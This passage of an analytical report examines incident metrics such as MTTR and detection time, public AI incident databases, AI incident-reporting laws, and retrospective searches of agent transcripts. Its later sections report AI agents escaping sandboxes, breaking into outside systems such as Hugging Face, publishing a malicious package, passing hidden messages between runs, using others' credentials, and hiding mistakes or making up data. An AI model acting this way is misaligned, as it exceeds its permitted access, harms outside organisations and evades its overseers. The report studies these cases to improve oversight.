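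This helps when both the change and the step it affects are known, but it doesn't show whether the whole system has become more reliable. For that, Davidovič recommended service level objectives, which are targets for what users receive, such as the share of requests that succeed. According to the summary of his later talk, *Measuring Reliability* (2022), however, the appeal of such targets can hide an inability to use data to answer whether reliability has improved.

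### Thousands of public outage reports

Three companies are a small sample, but Nash could repeat the experiment on more of them with the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects what organizations publish about their own software failures. Verica, a company that sold tools for testing software reliability, launched the database in 2021. According to ITOps Times, it then held 1,803 reports from 598 organizations, going back to 2008. By late 2022 it held almost 10,000 reports from 613 organizations, so most of the growth must have come from organizations that were already in it.

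The reports range from social media posts and status pages, where companies announce current problems, to long technical retrospectives. Nash's team records the organization, the date, the type of report, the technologies involved and the kind of impact. It also records the duration if the report states it or gives enough information to calculate it, and otherwise leaves the field empty.

Nash plotted the durations for each company, and the charts all had the same skewed shape. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* then describes a replication of Davidovič's experiment with an imaginary product, MTTReduce, that shortens every incident by 10%. The data covered about 7,000 incidents at nine or ten companies. In about a third of the comparisons, the average duration was longer with the product than without it. In many others, the product appeared to work much better than it did, which could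 mislead a buyer just as badly.

Larger samples make the results more reliable. CSO, a magazine for security managers, reports Verica's conclusion that a 10% cut produced no reliable fall in MTTR "regardless of sample size", which is too strong. In Nash's own chart, the company with thousands of incidents had by far the narrowest spread of results, although some runs still showed a change in the wrong direction. In Davidovič's data, Company C had the most incidents and about half the error rate of the other two companies. But as Nash points out, a company can get a larger sample only by having more incidents.

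In Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), Hochstein plots the resolution times of 591 incidents from 2025, taken from the status page of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. The plot is a control chart, a tool that factories use to spot when a process has gone wrong. It has limits above and below the average, which a stable process should rarely cross. Several incidents were far above the upper limit. Hochstein concludes that resolution times are fundamentally unpredictable and that MTTR will always be useless.

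The chart supports a weaker conclusion, because heavy-tailed data produce points above the limit even when nothing changes. If durations were lognormal with σ = 1.5 all year, about seven of 591 incidents would exceed the usual limit of three standard deviations above the average. With a bell curve, fewer than one would. So the chart can't be used to distinguish an unstable process from a stable one with a heavy tail, and a company with a stable process could still estimate its average if it had enough incidents.

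### Long incidents and serious incidents

Duration and severity were essentially uncorrelated in Nash's data, so managers can't justify a noisy average on the grounds that long incidents are the serious ones. Two of the companies did show an effect, but Nash calls it tiny and says no journal would treat it as a significant result.

In Cloudflare's record for 2025, the longest minor incident, an inconsistency between the company's storage service and a software kit from Amazon, lasted about 18 days. The longest major incident, a connection problem in Brazil, lasted about six days. The longest critical incident, the global network failure of November 18, lasted less than eight hours.

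One likely reason is that companies work harder on serious problems. When a whole network fails, every available engineer works on it, while an inconsistency that affects few customers can wait for weeks. That effort shortens the worst incidents, which hides the damage each extra hour does, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that speed is unimportant. Cloudflare's failure in November would presumably have been much worse if it had lasted 18 days.

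This explanation can't apply to time to detect, because people can't prioritize an incident they haven't noticed. The finding from outages is therefore weak evidence about whether slow detection of AI misbehavior is associated with greater harm.

### Who decides when an incident is over

Nash objects that start and end times are matters of judgment, which would be a problem even for a company with a million incidents. People don't always go back to correct the recorded times, and some records show an incident ending before it started.

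In one talk, Nash showed the audience several companies' average resolution times by quarter and guessed that people were already comparing Cloudflare with Atlassian. The video company Wistia had a very high average in one quarter because of the 116-hour log update. If Wistia had ten other incidents that quarter, averaging two hours each, that one entry would have raised the average from two hours to more than 12. Someone else at Wistia might have closed the entry on the first day or never opened it, and customers would have noticed no difference.

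Outsiders have to make even more of these decisions. Cloudflare wrote in one notice that staff noted unexpected behavior between 23:00 on January 13 and 15:45 the next day. Hochstein couldn't tell whether the problem lasted for all 16 hours and 45 minutes or staff had only detected it during that time, so he left it out, along with other incidents that had only one update. He also left out billing problems, the longest of which stayed open for 223 days. Adding that incident to the other 591 would have raised their average duration by about nine hours.

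More data reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a biased rule for starting or stopping the clock. A written rule helps with comparisons over time, because if a company always starts the clock too late by about the same amount, a real improvement can still show. But if the rule changes, or the people who apply it change their habits, the effect can look exactly like a change in performance.

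### The case for keeping MTTR

Habit is only part of the reason companies still use these measures. De Vesine and Luck, who work at the monitoring company Datadog, criticize MTTR but say that engineers can't simply tell a business not to measure. Defenders of the measures make several arguments, and the simulations bear on them differently.

The strongest argument is about scale. According to the O'Reilly case study, Azure has enough incidents to follow trends in detection and mitigation times, and uses percentiles where data are sparse or contain outliers. The simulations support this argument, since the error rate was lowest where there were the most incidents. However, few organizations have nearly as many incidents as Azure, and an AI developer whose agents caused that many serious incidents would have a safety problem more pressing than its choice of statistic.

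Another argument is that large improvements do show up in MTTR. Google's guidance on learning from incidents cites an account of how the retailer Lowe's reduced its MTTR by more than 80%. Davidovič's 10% test doesn't address a change that large, but his results can be used to estimate how large a fall each company could detect. With half a year's worth of incidents in each group, Company C could reliably detect a fall of about 30% in the duration of every incident. Company A would need a fall of about two thirds, and Company B about four fifths. A true fall of 80% would therefore probably be visible at all three, although Company B would be borderline. A before-and-after comparison at a real company would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new way of recording incidents.

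Datadog's *What Is MTTR?* says that MTTR is most useful when a company compares it with its own past values. The simulations cast doubt on this use, because both groups in each run came from one company's records and the comparison still often showed a change in the wrong direction.

Datadog also recommends separating incidents by severity before comparing them. Splitting helps if the groups have very different durations, because each group then varies less than the whole. But Nash found that severity and duration were barely related, so each severity group would have about the same spread as the whole and fewer incidents. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* suggests other ways to split them, including by whether monitoring or a customer discovered the problem. That looks more promising, because Azure took ten times as long to detect outages when customers found them. The oversight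 team could do the same, but it has only 25 incidents a quarter, so the groups would soon become very small.

Blameless also quotes one of its engineers, Kurt Andersen, who finds outliers more interesting than averages. An engineer who wants to know why one incident took 15 days doesn't need a significance test. The *Incident metrics pulse guide* similarly treats a change in MTTR as a reason to investigate, and says MTTR may rise even when things are getting better. The simulations don't rule out this use, but they imply that random variation would prompt many such investigations.

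Thresholds can be useful in much the same way. GitLab currently has four targets:

| Measure, over a rolling 30 days | Target |
|---|---|
| Median time from the start of customer impact to mitigation | Under 30 minutes |
| Share of incidents in the top two severity grades mitigated within 30 minutes | Over 80% |
| Number of incidents that took more than 60 minutes to mitigate | Falling toward zero |
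| Share of incidents in the top two severity grades detected internally | Over 80% |

None of these uses a mean, so a single enormous incident can't distort them. GitLab also uses the 60-minute limit to decide whether an incident requires a retrospective. That decision doesn't depend on how durations vary or how many incidents there were that month, because a long incident is worth examining even if it isn't evidence of a trend.

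The targets are less reliable as evidence of a trend. Suppose GitLab had 20 serious incidents a month and each had an 85% chance of mitigation within 30 minutes. It would beat the target in the long run but still miss it in about 35% of months. If a manager demanded an explanation for each miss, staff would often give one, but it would usually be wrong because the misses would be due to chance.

The targets also leave out unresolved incidents, because GitLab includes an incident only after someone has recorded that it was resolved. An incident that has been open for three weeks is therefore missing from all four figures. This may matter little for outages, which rarely last that long, but an oversight team that copied the rule would omit its worst open cases.

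### What carries over to AI oversight

Most of the public records come from status pages, which companies write for customers, not researchers. Hochstein says he has no idea how the time Cloudflare marks an incident as resolved relates to the time customers stop having trouble, and adds that this varies by customer. The VOID contains only organizations that chose to publish, and its simulations used only the nine or ten companies with suitable records. A company that reports only its most visible failures could have a very different distribution in its internal log.

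Companies on both sides of the debate over MTTR have commercial interests. Verica's 2022 report proposes closer study of incidents as an alternative to MTTR. Verica's announcement of the report names Jeli, which sold a product for studying incidents, as one of two sponsors. Datadog, Blameless and incident.io sell products for managing incidents. Any company can check the central result without taking anyone's word for it, by repeating Davidovič's procedure on its own log in an afternoon.

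A larger limitation is that Davidovič and Nash shortened every incident by the same percentage, whereas real improvements may affect some incidents much more than others. Suppose the oversight team introduces a weekly audit that catches anything the alerts have missed. The nine ordinary detection times stay the same, but the 365-hour case can now last no more than 168 hours. The mean falls from 40 hours to about 20, while the median doesn't change. However, the lucky discovery after 165 hours lowered the mean by almost the same amount, so one quarter's mean isn't enough to distinguish the audit's effect from good luck.

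In other ways, the simulations tested MTTR under favorable conditions. With a random split, the two groups differ only by chance and by the improvement. Two successive quarters can also differ in the number of customers, the staff on duty, the software in use and the logging rules, so a company that compares them has to deal with these differences as well as the randomness that Davidovič found.

The simulations could also treat the list of incidents as complete and model only how long each one lasted. That is reasonable for serious outages, because users complain when a website fails. But the oversight team can't assume that its own list is complete, and the incidents that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing.

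## Public AI incident databases: what their counts can tell

The oversight team's log leaves out every incident that nobody noticed. Public databases of AI incidents leave out more, because they include an incident only after someone, usually a journalist, has made it public. Researchers use them anyway because most of the world has no official record of AI incidents.

### Three databases, two collections

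The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission and check that AI was sufficiently involved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, prefers the AIID's records for their quality but notes that manual review is slow and that coverage leans toward English-language media and high-profile cases.

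The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded for all of 2025. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, left the monitor out because it is curated automatically and defines an incident more broadly.

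The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and adds risk categories and severity ratings, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

| Database | Source of entries | Who selects them | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly based on news reports | Human editors | 362 incidents in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | News in many languages | Software | 435 incidents in January 2026 |
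| MIT tracker | The AIID | The AIID's editors | 1,498 incidents in total by June 2026 |

The databases don't share a definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Li and colleagues point out that the AIID defines an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of skills, rarely appear in it.

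Many entries have little to do with how developers oversee their AI systems. In the MIT tracker's June 2026 data, 567 incidents involve malicious actors, such as fraudsters who clone a voice, and 314 fall under failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. The yearly total could therefore rise because criminals adopted a new tool, even if every developer's oversight of its own agents improved.

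### What 362 incidents can mean

The AIID's total was 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Chance is a poor explanation for the last increase, which is 55%, because the gap would be more than five standard errors if incidents were independent. The oversight team has too few incidents to detect a trend. The AIID has enough, but the cause of its trend is unclear.

The rising totals can't show whether safety work is falling behind deployment. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, take them as a sign that it is, and they may be right. But if AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025 and people noticed and reported the same share of incidents, then incidents per use fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure for only one harm, chatbots' responses to people at risk of self-harm, and found that it tripled that year.

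A survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey gives a different picture. The share of organizations that reported having had an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey has weaknesses too, since it excludes China and respondents can report only the incidents they know about.

The AIID's totals also change over time because editors keep adding incidents to past years. They have had the least time to do this for the newest year, so its total is probably too low compared with earlier ones. The effect varies by type of incident. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

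Entry counts are also hard to interpret because one entry can stand for one victim or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, but others summarized broad warnings or company statistics, and the researchers estimated that all 12 together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Entries therefore rose sixfold, while the cases they covered rose at least 5,000-fold. The researchers' estimate of the true number of cases, which draws on other data, rose by about two thirds.

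### Checking news reports against collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the AIID can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AIID with these reports, which they treated as the closest thing to the truth.

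Their approach comes from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had incomplete case counts but still had to act, so they sorted outbreaks into phases and matched their measures to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, without effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning that incidents persist at a high, stable rate
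5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

A government might simply watch a rare type of incident but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

The AIID held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 news reports, and had none at all in 57% of months. For the comparison, the researchers used the period that both records covered, in which the AIID had at most four incidents a month and California had up to 22 collisions. (They count 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

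The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two series have in common, here about 1.5%. News reports can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in each direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

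Small monthly counts explain some of the weak correlation. Suppose that collisions averaged eight a month with a standard deviation of five, and that the AIID picked up one in 13 of them at random, with no bias in what journalists covered. The correlation between the two monthly counts would still be only about 0.45. But with 85 months of data, an observed correlation of 0.123 is hard to reconcile with a true one above about 0.33, so small counts probably aren't the whole explanation. The two records also differ in scope, because the AIID's list included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which the researchers apparently removed only at a later step.

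Next, Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month, once from the AIID and once from the collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 of 85. Some agreement would happen by luck. Given how often each phase came up in each record, chance alone would produce 9.7%, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

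kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and pure chance gives 0, so 0.062 is barely better than guessing.

The method made some of that disagreement unavoidable. It counted the 46 months without any AIID incident as "no evidenced occurrence", but California had at least one collision every month, so none of the 46 could match. Excluding them favors the AIID, but the two records still agreed in only 13 of the remaining 39 months.

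The AIID also lacked three of the five lasting shifts that an algorithm found in the collision reports. The algorithm found three shifts in the AIID, two of which coincided with shifts in the collision reports. The missing shifts came in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, and the researchers tentatively link them to pandemic-era changes in testing and to the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

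### Dividing by miles

California's mileage figures cover December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, the number of incidents per month stayed almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving.

The decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The data are compatible with a decline almost three times as steep and also with a slight increase, so they do not show that the cars became safer. The comparison still shows how much the denominator matters, because someone who saw only the flat count, and not the large increase in miles driven, might have concluded that safety had stalled.

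Dividing incidents by mileage corrects only for exposure. The incidents in this calculation appear to come from the AIID, and the same study found that AIID counts barely track actual collisions. If journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi crashes as the cars became familiar, the calculated rate per mile would fall even if the actual rate stayed the same.

### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues recommend panels of experts who know the industry and can combine the incident reports with that knowledge, much as public health officials declare the phase of an epidemic. They don't think a better algorithm would solve the problem.

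They support this with a worked example that uses only the AIID and general knowledge of the industry. They set aside Teslas, focused on California, and assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. From the reports, they then identified three events: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's exit. They say that this identifies two of the shifts that matter most for policy.

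This is a reasonable way to read the reports but a weak test of panels, because the researchers already had the collision data when they worked through the example and did not convene a panel. The nearest shifts in the collision record came in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the two Cruise events. More importantly, the researchers assume that cars don't become more dangerous, which is what a safety measure is supposed to test. They acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A stronger test would give several panels the AIID reports without the collision data, ask each to assign a phase to every month, and recalculate kappa.

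Public statements by incident databases can have a large effect. In early 2026 the AIID wrote on its blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study".

The researchers' second case was deepfakes, with 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and no official record to check them against. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used Google searches to adjust for media attention. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count rose sharply, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

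The jump persisted when the researchers varied their settings, which shows that the result is stable but not that it is right. If bookmarks are a poor guide to how many people use the tools, every version of the analysis has the same flaw. The choice of phase was also partly a judgment. The six-phase rules labeled the latest period "endemic mitigated", but the researchers knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They therefore changed the label to "unmitigated", to which a regulator would respond very differently.

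### Is AI harm heavy-tailed?

If a few incidents cause most of the harm from AI, a yearly count is a poor measure of total harm, and average severity is as unreliable as MTTR. The number of people affected in the chatbot entries ranges from one to thousands, which suggests that harm could be this concentrated. The MIT tracker seems the obvious place to check this because it rates severity.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed its 44,940 ratings of 1,498 incidents. Each incident has scores from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Each type has separate scores for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that can be inferred from the description.

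Their tools come from the study of inequality. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income received by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The Gini index reduces the curve to one number, which is higher when income is more concentrated. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities, here the direct, indirect and inferred ratings.

Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each harm rating from 1 to 5 rather than measuring the amount of harm. Their index is high when most incidents have the same rating, whichever rating that is. If every incident had the same rating for all three kinds of harm, the formula would give 0.462. Environmental harm ranked first, at 0.461, because almost all incidents had low ratings for environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, though they also suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer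 look.

These ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank incidents without measuring how far apart they are, so even a better index could not reveal a heavy tail in them. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. The table compares those two groups under two invented scales, both of which assign a $1,000 loss to a rating of 1.

| | Total loss, 1,166 incidents rated 1 | Total loss, ten incidents rated 5 | Share of the two groups' losses from the ten |
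|---|---|---|---|
| Each step up adds $1,000 | $1.2 million | $50,000 | 4% |
| Each step up multiplies the loss by ten | $1.2 million | $100 million | 99% |

The ratings fit both scales equally well, but the worst incidents hardly matter on the first and account for nearly all the harm on the second. The ratings also stop at 5, so a loss of $10 million and a loss of $10 billion could receive the same rating, even though a study of the tail needs to distinguish them.

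Researchers would need many measurements of harm, such as dollars lost or people injured, rather than counts of incidents. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to reliably find where a power law began. News coverage would distort even these measurements. If an incident with ten times the harm were twice as likely to reach the news, the tail exponent in the database would be about 0.3 lower than the true one. Harms with a true exponent of 1.2, which have a finite average, would then appear to have an exponent of 0.9, which implies an infinite average. The tracker doesn't settle how heavy the tail of harms is, so a safety program would be unwise to plan as if extreme cases were negligible.

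### What reporting laws add

Mandatory reports don't depend on what journalists find interesting, so California's collision reports could serve as a check on the AIID. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require, or will soon require, developers of the most advanced AI models to report incidents. The table covers all these laws except Illinois's, which is similar to California's.

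| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery, with a shorter limit for the gravest cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents", with the same definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" |

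CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that reporting deadlines also vary with severity under the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act separately requires incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but an amendment postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

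The thresholds for a critical safety incident are much higher than "any collision". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The catastrophic category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

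In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had expected this to be arguable. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out three of the four categories. For the fourth, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely used every available means to solve their task, and a material increase in catastrophic risk was even harder to show.

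OpenAI did notify the European Union of the breach, although the AI Act's wording hardly required it. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that only the property category could cover the breach, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. An official count would therefore depend partly on the jurisdiction and on how a company's lawyers interpret the definition.

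### What an official count would be worth

California will publish only a yearly aggregate of the reports it receives. If the first aggregate is zero, there may have been no critical safety incidents, or developers may have failed to report them. The chair of the legislative committee that held the August hearing said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A small number would be almost as hard to interpret, because the state would need to expect about 46 reports in the first year to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the rate of reports. The reporting threshold excludes the Hugging Face breach, so it is unlikely to produce close to that many.

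The reports would also lack a denominator. Under SB 53, a developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description, but not the number of agent runs or hours of work in the same period. California collects mileage from companies that test self-driving cars, but it has no equivalent figure for AI agents, so regulators couldn't tell whether a rise in reports came from greater use or greater danger.

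Coverage is also uneven. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that New York's law selects models by the computing power and money spent on training, which are poor indicators of how much freedom an agent has or which tools it can use. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to them after release. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend to the companies that deploy the models.

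California may change its definition. *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed in September 2026, describes recent cases of AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols. According to LawAI, the order directs a state agency to recommend a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes making observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, reportable whether or not they cause harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

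A lower threshold would produce more reports, and therefore more statistical power. It would also make the count jump in the first year, even if AI systems behaved as before. The state could avoid a false alarm by publishing the count under both the old and new thresholds for a year or two.

None of this would help with incidents that a developer never discovers, because California's deadline starts only once an incident is discovered. LawAI therefore recommends that the law also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

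## Searches of past AI activity: incidents found months late

A developer can find an incident months after everyone missed it, because AI agents leave detailed records, including transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a run. A retrospective search looks through stored records for such missed incidents, and AI developers made several large ones in 2026. The results are the best public evidence of how long AI incidents can stay hidden. They also show clearly what goes wrong with an average time to detect when the list of incidents is incomplete.

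### How one disclosure led to 481 million transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records of hacking tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic reported on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of those runs, about four in every 100,000, and the earliest dated from April. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and until the search neither Anthropic nor the partner that built them knew that they did.

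Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The search missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that was going to investigate the incidents. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model reviewed the resulting 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

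This is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens more such break-ins. It is weaker evidence that they contain none, because the search's designers already knew what the four looked like. The first stage also excluded every transcript without signs of internet access, so transcripts of an agent misusing only internal systems might never have reached the second stage.

Anthropic described milder cases in October. Besides the form and the paid data mentioned earlier, they included models that ran commands on a server without permission and got around the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The list may grow, since it includes only the cases Anthropic had identified by then.

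OpenAI had published six more cases on September 16. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, made up data, used other people's credentials, uploaded files to public sites and passed messages between training runs that were meant to be separate. All six cases involved unreleased models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). One case covers 27 occasions on which a model wrote unauthorized instructions into its own notes, so six is closer to a count of behaviors than of events.

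OpenAI also set itself deadlines for disclosure. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organizations, take longer. As under California's law, the time limit starts only after someone has noticed the case.

Ten days later, a much larger number came out. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. This number is not comparable to Anthropic's four incidents, because the episodes under examination had not yet been confirmed as incidents and some came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

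### Who noticed, and when

The table lists the disclosed incidents with at least some public dates, in the order they happened. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Who noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic, by retrospective search | September 9 |
| Three other Claude models break into outside systems | April at the earliest | July 24 | Anthropic, by retrospective search | July 30 |
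| OpenAI agents send over 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site and get around a filter | April to June | Not public | Outside researchers | September 26, in the press |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16 at Hugging Face, July 19–20 at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI security alert | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Agents act outside the limits of AISI's hacking exercise | July 25–28 | July 28 | An AISI security alert | August 4 |
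| An OpenAI agent gets out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring | September 26 |

OpenAI's six September cases are missing because few of their dates are public. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as observed by the company in the six months before its publication. If both statements are exact, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the October case.

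The Hugging Face row is less precise than it looks because it depends on what counts as noticing. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first forbidden message for other agents on May 12. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to the agents' message board but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. The alert that led to a full investigation came on July 19.

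The time to detect is therefore about two weeks, 46 days, 54 days or 68 days if measured from May 12, and eight days if measured from the break-in on July 11. Most of the longer delay had little to do with monitoring tools, because people had seen the behavior but had not judged it serious, or had not told others who would have.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned three days later that its own agents were responsible.

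Similarly, in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public registry for Python software, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By one definition, that part of the incident was detected in about an hour, but Anthropic didn't know about it until it searched its transcripts.

An oversight team could avoid some of this confusion by recording when a person or tool first detected a sign of each incident and when someone with the authority to stop it decided it was real. A long delay before the first detection suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between detection and decision suggests poor escalation, which a better monitor won't fix.

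### An average that rises when oversight improves

Delays in the table fall from seven months at the top to 15 minutes at the bottom. Some of that drop is probably a real improvement, because both companies extended their monitoring after July. But some of it occurs because later incidents had less time to stay hidden. By early December, an incident from January could have stayed hidden for ten months, but one from September 20 for only 11 weeks. If another agent misbehaved in September and nobody finds out until April 2027, the table can't yet include that incident or its long delay.

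The record includes only incidents that have already been found, a condition statisticians call right truncation. The recent incidents in it therefore all have short detection delays, which makes detection look faster than it is.

Sorting by date of discovery produces the opposite error. Suppose a company finds three incidents, each three months old, so its MTTD is three months. It then searches harder and finds a fourth that is seven months old. The average becomes

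(3 + 3 + 3 + 7) / 4 = 4 months

The MTTD has risen by a third, even though the company now knows about an incident it had been missing. Something similar happened to Anthropic in July and August, and its average would have looked better if it had stopped after the first search.

Even if the list were complete, the three-month delay in this example would be weak evidence of how well monitoring works. Anthropic searched in late July because OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21. If OpenAI had made it a month earlier, Anthropic would presumably have found the April incidents a month sooner with the same monitoring.

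### Late finds as censored observations

The time routine monitoring takes to notice each incident is a more useful measure. For the January break-in, that time is more than seven months, because monitoring still hadn't noticed it when the search found it. This is a censored observation, meaning that the full duration is unknown because the awaited event has not yet happened. All four of Anthropic's incidents are censored in this sense, so there is no average to calculate. Reporting that monitoring had noticed none of the four after up to seven months is fairer than giving any number of days.

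A survival curve can combine incidents found by monitoring with those found by a later search. It gives the share of incidents still unnoticed after a given time. Suppose monitoring found six incidents, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 days. The oversight team then searches a year of stored runs and finds four more, which had gone unnoticed for 4, 30, 90 and 200 days.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, produces a curve that starts at 100% and drops each time monitoring finds an incident. At each drop, the analyst multiplies the curve's previous value by the share of incidents unnoticed just before that point that stayed unnoticed.

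| Day | Unnoticed just before | Found by monitoring | Estimated share still unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
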